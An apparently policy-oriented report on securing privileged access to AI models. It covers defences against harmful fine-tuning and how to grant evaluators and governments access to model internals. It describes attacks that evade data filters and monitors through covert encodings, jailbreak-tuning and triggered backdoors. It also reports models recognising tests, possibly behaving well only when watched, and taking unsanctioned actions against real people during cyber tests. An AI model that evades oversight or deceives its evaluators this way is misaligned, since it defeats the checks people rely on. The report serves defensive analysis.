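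| Testing the result | Models that answer harmful requests openly | Behaviour that appears only with a trigger or a code |
| Monitoring in use | Readable harmful answers | Harmful answers disguised as ordinary text |

### Screening customers and their data

Published tests have concentrated on the last four checkpoints, so there is little evidence on how much customer screening helps. Screening should deter people who don't want a harmful model traced to them, and it makes a ban harder to evade. Price alone keeps few people out, since a fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 on average in a 2025 study of attacks on commercial services.

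The first defense is a filter on the customer's training data. OpenAI's service rejects a dataset if too many of its examples break the company's usage policies. This stops the crudest version of the 2023 attack, in which every example is openly harmful. It can't stop accidental damage, because harmless examples don't break any policy.

Filters also struggle when one sample contains both harmful and harmless material. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this mixing substantially reduced how often several guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe text, flagged a sample. A better guardrail might fix this, since the harmful text is still in the sample.

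### A limit on inspecting samples one at a time

Some attacks leave no evidence in any single sample, so even a better filter for individual samples would miss them. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) examined what they call pointwise defences, which judge each training example or conversation separately. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

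Their argument starts from the fact that a model can word a harmless answer in several equally natural ways, so its choice of wording can carry information. Similarly, a prison censor who reads letters one at a time, however carefully, can miss a message if the correspondents have agreed on hidden meanings for everyday phrases, because no single letter looks suspicious. Fine-tuning lets an attacker teach a model such a code. The harm is in the relationship between the samples, so a filter that approves every natural and harmless sample must approve these too. To catch them, it would have to reject many legitimate samples that look just like them.

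Davies and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and both got past its data screening. The tuned models then answered multiple-choice questions about making explosives and violating copyright. The researchers also built two monitors of their own, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. They compared the new attacks with two older ones that write harmful text in code:

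| Correct, unblocked answers from GPT-4o | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| New attack, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Coded text, first scheme | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Coded text, second scheme | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

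The test sets had only 61 and 39 questions, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between the new and old attacks is far larger than that. The monitors often flagged coded text because it looked odd, even when they couldn't decode it. They had much less reason to flag the new attacks, and Davies and colleagues attribute the flags on the second version to monitor errors. In a further test, the attacks still worked on most questions when the training data contained no harmful text at all.

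The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older attack that encoded its harmful data and got through four layers of defence on GPT-4: data screening, added safety examples, testing after training, and classifiers on the model's outputs. By 2025, Davies and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode such text unaided. Better models have made this kind of hidden data easier to catch, but the argument about pointwise filters doesn't depend on how well the filter can decode text.

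The result also has limits for the attacker. Davies and colleagues tested nothing longer than answers to four-option questions, which carry only two bits of information each. They do not consider their attack the most practical available. They designed it to defeat only defences that treat each sample separately, although they also showed that an attacker could make it harder to compare samples.

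### Jailbreak-tuning on commercial services

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to become especially susceptible to particular jailbreaks. They attacked OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, three of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, all through fine-tuning services offered by the companies or their partners.

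The answers were graded with StrongREJECT, a test that scores a response from 0 (useless to someone with a harmful request) to 1 (as useful as possible). The strongest type of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored about 0.35 on GPT-4o, and several strong jailbreaks used without fine-tuning scored below 0.6 on every model tested. Jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning, which suggests that a provider could test prompts, without fine-tuning a model, to decide which fine-tuning attacks to prepare for.

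Murphy and colleagues found that OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, the service that hosts Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning, screened training data and that Google's Vertex AI did not. Screening forced attackers to hide a small amount of harmful data among harmless examples, but it didn't stop them. It still had some value, because diluting the data weakened the attack. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the researchers could also train on harmful data alone, doing so raised harmfulness by around 50 percentage points compared with the diluted data. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the diluted data already worked well.

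Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, and so less useful to a criminal. After jailbreak-tuning, three of the four OpenAI models tested kept roughly their original scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability. But MMLU doesn't measure skill at harmful tasks, and StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are without checking whether they are correct. The study therefore shows that the tuned models complied with almost any request, but not how useful their answers would be.

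Murphy and colleagues advise developers to assume that anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards. They say that before offering fine-tuning, a developer should test what the model can do without them and make a formal case that it still couldn't cause severe harm. The decision to offer fine-tuning then depends on the model's capabilities rather than the quality of its filters.

### Defences built into training

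Since data filters miss so much, researchers have tried to make the training itself resist harmful changes. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, sorts these defences by when the provider applies them. Some prepare the model before any customer fine-tunes it. Others work during fine-tuning, for example by reducing the influence of examples that look unsafe. A third group is meant to repair the model afterwards, for instance by removing the weights that seem most responsible for harmful behaviour.

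An and colleagues' defence belongs to the second group. It adjusts training token by token, so it can treat the harmful part of a mixed sample differently from the rest, whereas a filter has to accept or reject the whole sample.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested the first group. They classified fifteen recent defences and found two basic strategies. One tries to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other lets it learn but tries to make its general abilities collapse at the same time, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Several defences rehearse an attack in advance and train the model to withstand it:

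$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\theta'$ is the weights after a short simulated attack. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is both safe and useful, $R$ is a penalty if the attacked model behaves in a way the defender wants to prevent, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. The weakness is that if the simulated attack lasts ten steps, nothing in the formula ensures that the model still resists a real attack at step 1,000.

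To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers built six of the fifteen defences into four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained each defended model on harmful data for longer than is usual in tests of such defences, at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. At the highest learning rate on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the model with no defence reached 0.528.

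One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defended model was less capable even before the attack, scoring 0.425 on general ability compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. In some other runs, the attacker ended up with a less capable model. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the end, but the ability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255.

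Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once and used a single harmful dataset, so the exact numbers could change. They also assumed an attacker who has the weights and can train for as long as she likes. Their results show that a developer shouldn't rely on these methods to protect an open-weight release. The same methods might still work in a hosted service, where the provider can cap the length of a job and keep its defence running throughout.

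### Auditing the whole job

A provider holds the full dataset, the original model and the tuned model, which gives it another advantage over someone who sees one sample at a time. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to rate the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The agent could read examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, ask both models the same question, write code, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests.

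Comparing the two models matters because a simple safety test often misses an attack. In one audit, a tuned model gave harmful answers to 31% of test requests when the agent included the attacker's trigger and to under 1% when it didn't. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would pass that model. The agent could often work out the trigger or learn a code from the training data, then use it to question the model.

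The researchers tried the agent on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each one 20 times. The attacks had all escaped basic moderation of their data. The detection rate depended heavily on what the agent could use:

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
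| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions, and a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

With all its tools and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flagged one harmless job in a hundred, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on an attack whose training data was only strings of numbers. More tools didn't always help. When the researchers allowed no false positives, the agent with every tool caught 6.2% of attacks, while the agent with the adapted safety test but no summaries or code caught 45.3%.

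Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One harmless job used Alpaca, a common dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, and the agent got the tuned model to answer a harmful request that the original had refused. Researchers found this kind of accidental damage in 2023. Other alarms were plain errors, such as the high scores the agent gave a job on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information.

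Two other methods look inside the tuned model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a LoRA add-on that makes a tuned model describe what it has learned, though the description may be wrong. The paper tests the add-on on nine models, each trained to answer harmful requests in a different code. A second program condensed each model's reports into five guesses, and 57.8% of the time one of the five was right. The method identified the hidden behaviour at least once for seven of the nine codes, although the add-on's training had included nothing like them. The 57.8% isn't comparable with the agent's 56.2%, because it comes from lists of five guesses about models known to be harmful and doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless one.

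*CANARY* (2026) proposes checking a fine-tuned model by computing a score from its activations on a set of unlabelled prompts, without generating any text. The theory is that harmful training detectably changes the activations before it affects the model's answers. A hosted provider can run this check on every fine-tuning job because it already has the activations.

### How many alarms reviewers would face

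Suppose a provider handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. At the agent's best setting, it would catch 56.2% of the 10, or between five and six. It would also flag 1% of the 9,990 harmless jobs, or about 100. The chance that a flagged job is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.562 \times 0.001}{0.562 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.053$$

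so reviewers would face about 106 alarms, of which roughly one in 19 would be real. Four or five malicious jobs would go through without an alarm.

Loosening the threshold makes little sense. At a 5% false-positive rate, the agent caught 60.1% of attacks. In this example, that means catching less than half an additional malicious job and raising about 400 more false alarms.

A hundred false alarms in 10,000 jobs is manageable, since one person spending an hour on each could review them all in under three weeks. A simple audit by the agent cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job itself, though audits with all the tools cost more. Missed attacks are a bigger problem, especially if an attacker can try again. At this detection rate, an attacker who could open a new account after every rejection would need a little over two attempts on average to get a malicious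 job through. Customer screening would help most here, by making new accounts hard to get.

The 1% figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to over 5%, or from three to more than 500 false alarms in this example. They weren't independent, because they covered the same five jobs 20 times each. Egler and colleagues chose some of those jobs because they were hard to classify, so a provider with mostly routine customers might see fewer false alarms. The share of malicious jobs the agent would catch is just as uncertain, because real attackers would favour whichever attack it catches least.

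Running several audits on each job seems to help. In one version, a supervising agent read the reports of ten separate audits before giving its own score. Using only the training data and questions to the models, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%. In the example, this method would catch about five malicious jobs with perhaps no false alarms, but each audit would cost at least ten times as much. Seeing no false alarms in 100 audits is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 300 false alarms in the example.

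Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, and a newer one might do better. Egler and colleagues don't consider their agent ready for production. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect attackers to look for data that it can't understand or that misleads it.

### Monitoring the finished model

After a fine-tuning job passes every earlier check, the provider can still monitor how the customer uses the tuned model and switch it off if necessary. Monitoring works best against attacks that only remove refusals, because the resulting answers are plainly harmful and an ordinary output filter can detect them. But Murphy and colleagues collected detailed harmful answers from their tuned models through commercial services, so any monitoring those services had at the time did not reliably block such answers.

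Davies and colleagues' results also apply to this checkpoint, because their monitors check conversations one at a time. A monitor that checked a customer's conversations together might detect patterns that don't show up in any single one, but it would have to find them among a great deal of unrelated traffic. Davies and colleagues expect such audits to be expensive and to raise false alarms. A cheaper option is to use the results of the earlier checks. If an audit gives a job a medium risk score, the provider could release the model but store and review more of its conversations.

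### Who still offers fine-tuning

The three main studies of hosted fine-tuning services all tested attacks on OpenAI's service, which is now closing. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can train models until 6 January 2027.

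OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because demand is falling. It told developers in an email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

Customers' tuned models will not last much longer than the service. In May, a customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 variants were available for training on example answers. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with all customer-tuned versions of them, on 14 January 2027. Someone who finishes training a GPT-4.1 model on the service's last day will be able to use it for about a week.

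Google and Amazon still sell fine-tuning. Google Cloud offers two kinds for its Gemini models: supervised tuning, which uses example answers, and preference tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation after the job, but this is a preview feature that customers must switch on. An attacker would leave it off, so it can't replace a safety check by the provider. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that Google did not screen training data, though it may have started since then.

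The models that customers can fine-tune on Amazon Bedrock include most of Amazon's Nova family and Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* announced a second method, reinforcement fine-tuning, for open models from OpenAI and Qwen. The model learns from scores on its own answers, and customers can supply the scoring code, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The data screening that Murphy and colleagues encountered on Bedrock examined example answers. A reinforcement job may contain no example answers, so a provider would also have to check the prompts and the scoring code.

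Thinking Machines Lab runs a fine-tuning platform called Tinker. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated in July, forbids customers to disable or remove a model's safety measures and makes them responsible for anyone who uses the model through their products. The policy also covers people who download model weights. It does not describe any screening of customers or their data.

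As with steering, the risk depends on which model a provider offers for fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, so an attacker can find newer open-weight models. A provider that offered fine-tuning on its strongest closed model would have much more reason to audit every job.

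## Deciding who should hold which access

A provider that has closed its forgotten endpoints and audits its fine-tuning jobs still has to decide who should get privileged access. Customers, academic researchers, outside evaluators and governments all ask for more access than a chat interface provides. Employees and AI agents also have access, but a provider controls them in other ways.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists white-box access as typical for a company's own teams, grey-box access for trusted outside auditors, and either one for regulators. It lists black-box access as typical for academics, civil society groups and ordinary users. Charnock and colleagues found, however, that outside auditors of the leading closed models often get only black-box access.

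### Customers and academic researchers

Customers mostly want fine-tuning and log-probabilities, the latter to judge how confident a model is. Most could work within limits based on the known attacks: log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, no logit bias in the same request, and an audit of each fine-tuning job. Few customers need activations. An exception is easy to make for someone who rents a whole server for an open model, because the activations on that server come from her own users' prompts.

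Some customers receive much more access than that. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around an earlier Mythos model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards. Because of this, partners hold privileged access even if they only send the model prompts, and Anthropic depends more on having chosen them well.

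Academics want to find out how models work and check what developers report about them. They need access to a model's internals and to a version that doesn't change, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that the developer has since updated. The risks are that a researcher publishes a weakness before the developer fixes it, or stores sensitive material on a poorly protected university computer.

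Researchers who can work with an open model already have a remote service. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models for people who lack the hardware. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer with a library called NNsight, marks the values she wants back and submits the experiment with her account key. The service runs it on a shared copy of the model and returns those values. She can change activations during her own request, but she can't change the model for other users, and she can use only the models the service hosts.

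The project makes research on large models affordable. Anyone can download the weights, so the project doesn't have to keep them secret, and its success is little evidence that a similar interface could protect a closed model.

### The case for letting evaluators inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. She can prove that a fault exists by finding a harmful answer, but she can't rule out faults that only untried prompts would reveal.

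Access to internals helps an evaluator search for a model's weaknesses. She can use gradients to find weak points efficiently, whereas some black-box methods must estimate them from many queries. She can also change the activations directly, which may expose a backdoor that no likely prompt would trigger. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed.

Casper and colleagues also note that researchers built some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of open models, then tried them on the closed ones. This is evidence that gradients are valuable, but it also shows that an evaluator can find serious faults in a closed model without seeing inside it.

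One of their examples is an evaluator who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access she can only compare answers, but with access to activations she can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, she has good evidence that the model won't pander, because its activations don't seem to encode the difference. The classifier would probably seldom fail on a capable model, since Anthropic's natural language autoencoders showed Claude inferring users' traits from slight cues. A model can also represent a user's politics without pandering to them, so the evaluator would still need to test its behaviour.

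A newer argument for giving outside evaluators white-box access is that models increasingly recognise tests. A deceptive model that knows it is being tested could behave well until its release. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, says evaluators need white-box access to counter this, especially when a model doesn't mention in its chain of thought that it suspects a test.

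*Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post, quotes an Anthropic system card on tests of a Claude model. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic ran its own tests while suppressing one of the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more.

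Ivanov guesses that Apollo, the outside evaluator, lacked white-box access. If he is right, the developer could run an informative experiment that Apollo could not. The experiment would need a careful control, because some of the extra misbehaviour could come from the steering itself. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering in random directions also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

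### What developers stand to lose

Developers have argued that outsiders don't need such access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated, and experience with models that can tell when they are being tested counts against it.

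The security objection is more serious, and Charnock and colleagues raise it even though they favour wider access. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model or probe its safety filters learns which methods of bypassing the filters work, and her notes would help an attacker who stole them. A malicious evaluator could ask a version without refusal training to help with a cyberattack. A firm that reviews several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

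Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than auditors do, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. Even so, each auditor adds to the number of people who could leak something, because auditors don't replace employees.

Testing can also harm outsiders. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. The institute changed its evaluation protocols as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Withholding activations wouldn't have prevented the harm, because the models caused it by acting on other people's systems. A developer should therefore ask how an evaluator will contain a model as well as protect its secrets.

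### Access without possession

Model internals are useful to both evaluators and thieves, so it matters a great deal whether evaluators can use them without being able to keep a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give evaluators this kind of access.

With a remote interface, the evaluator sends her analysis to the developer's servers and gets back the results, while the weights stay with the developer. In one version, she first gets a mock model and mock data to build and debug her tests on. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real model.

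Designing an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure is an open research problem. Some combinations of internal values would let someone reconstruct the weights even if the weights never left the server. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's final layer through an ordinary customer interface. Sharing a small subset of the weights, however, would probably do little harm. Somebody therefore has to judge individual requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a request and have the dispute adjudicated.

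On-site work gives evaluators more freedom. They visit the developer and work with the full model in a secure room, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. However, they have to travel and be on the premises for as long as the work takes. Developers already bind their employees with confidentiality agreements, but Casper and colleagues are unsure that such agreements would work as well on visiting evaluators without new laws to back them.

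Charnock and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, escorts for visitors, and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' devices. These precautions take staff time, and a developer may have few people who know how to run them.

In principle, an evaluator could run a confidential test on a secret model inside a secure enclave (hardware-protected memory) without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools too slow for large computations and too burdensome to rely on at scale. Today's enclaves also require all parties to be online at once. The gap that the NEAR AI intrusion exposed also applies here, because the evaluator needs to run her own code inside the enclave. The developer would have to review that code first or limit what it can send out.

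Contracts and professional rules can support any of these arrangements. Financial auditors, for example, work under confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and laws against conflicts of interest. Such rules deter leaks and make them punishable, but they can't retrieve a copied model.

Remote interfaces, on-site rooms and enclaves mainly protect the weights. Evaluators can still remember a vulnerability or misuse a version of the model without safeguards, so the developer has to vet them too.

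### Three access levels

An evaluator's access depends on more than the channels she can use. Without information about the model or time to design tests, she may get little from its activations. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine model access, information and time into three levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs and chains of thought; versions from different points in training; a version without refusal training; control over whether filters are on | Unfiltered fine-tuning; control over how the software picks tokens; log-probabilities; the filters' verdicts | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with any loss function; the filters themselves |
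| Information | Topics covered in training; system prompt; safeguards and how well they perform | Detailed methods of internal tests; tool configurations and settings | Contents of datasets; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

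Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer level 2 now, because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the risk. They regard level 3 as experimental. Their general classification counts some activations as grey-box access, but they list none under level 2 and all of them under level 3, so neither level fits an evaluator who wants to read only a few layers.

Brundage and colleagues also propose numbered levels, but theirs measure how much confidence an audit provides. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security and the AI systems it uses internally. Auditors would interview staff and see governance records and model internals, with more access when they are asked to give more assurance. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides.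 At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material on-site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could summarise the material, but the auditors would have to trust the summary.

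Stephen Casper co-wrote all three of these works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in evaluating models. Their experience is valuable, but their organisations would benefit from wider access.

### What the EU Code asks for

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to make sense of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which could pose "systemic" risks such as enabling large cyberattacks. Developers who sign it promise to give the teams that evaluate these models "adequate access". This includes, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of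 the model with the fewest safeguards. The same standard applies to independent outside evaluators. Developers must also consider how deeper access could endanger the model's security, and protect against those risks.

The phrase "as appropriate" gives developers considerable discretion. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Developers may meet this definition through best practices, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to these standards in order, from black-box access as best practice to white-box access as more innovative.

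Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. Theirs ranks access by how established it is, whereas the definition starts from the purpose of the test. If an evaluator can check for a hidden behaviour only by reading activations, access to them is arguably necessary for that check, even if few developers provide it. The Code also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, which fits poorly with treating level 1 as the minimum. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

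The time allowance is also flexible. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, although Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe it as a requirement.

Developers can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and no riskier than, one that has already passed the full process. They can also skip it if they search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

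A separate commitment, probably the most useful one for academics, covers models already on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Activations aren't on the list. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They normally can't delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

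Under the Code, developers also need an outside evaluator's permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of her tests. This stops them from studying the test or training the model to pass it, but it removes the evidence they would use to spot misuse. A sensible compromise would be to record only who connected, when, and how much data left the server, since that reveals little about the test.

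Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, however, according to its stated objectives, as reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition by Zacherl (2025).

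### What governments can demand

Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has collected is not enough. The Commission can then request access to the model rather than rely on voluntary access, and must give its reasons and a deadline.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, that access can include the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The European Commission can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have, as long as it is appropriate to the evaluation. This goes beyond level 3, which doesn't include the weights.

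The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logs of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to keep an evaluation sound and confidential. A provider that could watch the test might work out what the investigators suspect. But if somebody stole an investigator's account, the provider would have no record of what the thief did, so the Commission would need to keep good logs of its own.

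The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. They must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. In judging an expert's independence, it considers their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it could count against the most experienced evaluators, who gained much of their experience by working with developers.

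These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step. If those fail, the AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or have a model withdrawn.

It is less clear whether the EU AI Office has enough staff to use the access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. (Charnock's paper has a co-author who works at Pour Demain.) If the office received a model's weights without the staff to protect them, it would create a new target for thieves.

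### Who has received access so far

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so developers may have granted undisclosed access. Anthropic had, however, given some customers limited access to its model internals through a steering trial.

Evaluators have also had little time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release got about a week, compared with 20 business days in the Code's example.

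Governments have seen more of the safeguards around models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards before deploying them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the two bodies details such as classifier scores and known vulnerabilities.

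The UK institute has tested unreleased models too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four leading models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage.

The broadest access in 2026 went to METR, an independent evaluator. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to the most capable models they were using internally, including raw chains of thought. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, or 21 weekdays, which is about as long as the Code suggests. But raw chains of thought belong to level 1 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Two months after the assessment ended, Apollo Research was still arguing for white-box access.

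Developers can also stop providing voluntary access. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had not given the UK institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release, although similar US organisations had received it. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. In April, the institute had reported that an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision on Mythos 5.1.

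### Matching roles to channels

A developer of a closed model could start from the following defaults. They are a judgement based on the attacks and arrangements described so far, since no published standard is this detailed.

| Role | Log-probabilities | Fine-tuning | Reading activations | Steering and gradients | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Top few tokens | Yes, with an audit of each job | No | No | No |
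| Academic researcher | More tokens, for an approved project | Yes, on a separate copy | Open models first; closed models for an approved project | Open models first | No |
| Outside evaluator | Yes | Yes, unfiltered, on a separate copy | Yes, on the developer's servers | When the test requires it | No |
| Government evaluator | Yes | Yes, on a separate copy | Yes | When the test requires it | Only under a legal order; on-site use preferred |

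The reason for a request can justify an exception. For example, an outside evaluator might ask for access to an unreleased model's activations for 20 working days to check whether the model recognises her tests without saying so.

The developer should first ask whether the researcher could answer her question with less access. She probably couldn't, because she is looking for signs that the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so in its answers or chain of thought. Reading activations is enough for that. She would have to steer the model to learn how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, but she hasn't asked to do that, so the developer can leave out steering access for now.

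If the developer gives her a separate copy of the model that handles no customer traffic, she could recover only her own prompts from the activations.

The model itself is harder to protect. Suppose it has 70 billion weights and an internal width of 8,192, and stores each number in two bytes. The weights take up 140 gigabytes. If she runs 10 million tokens of tests and saves the activations from a single layer, she will have

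$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 164 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A download limit high enough for her activations would also let someone copy the whole model. The Code lists limits on output among the ways to protect weights, but a limit would work here only if the activations stayed on the developer's servers. She could analyse them there and take away one two-byte score per token, or 20 megabytes in total. Copying the weights at that rate would take 7,000 projects like hers.

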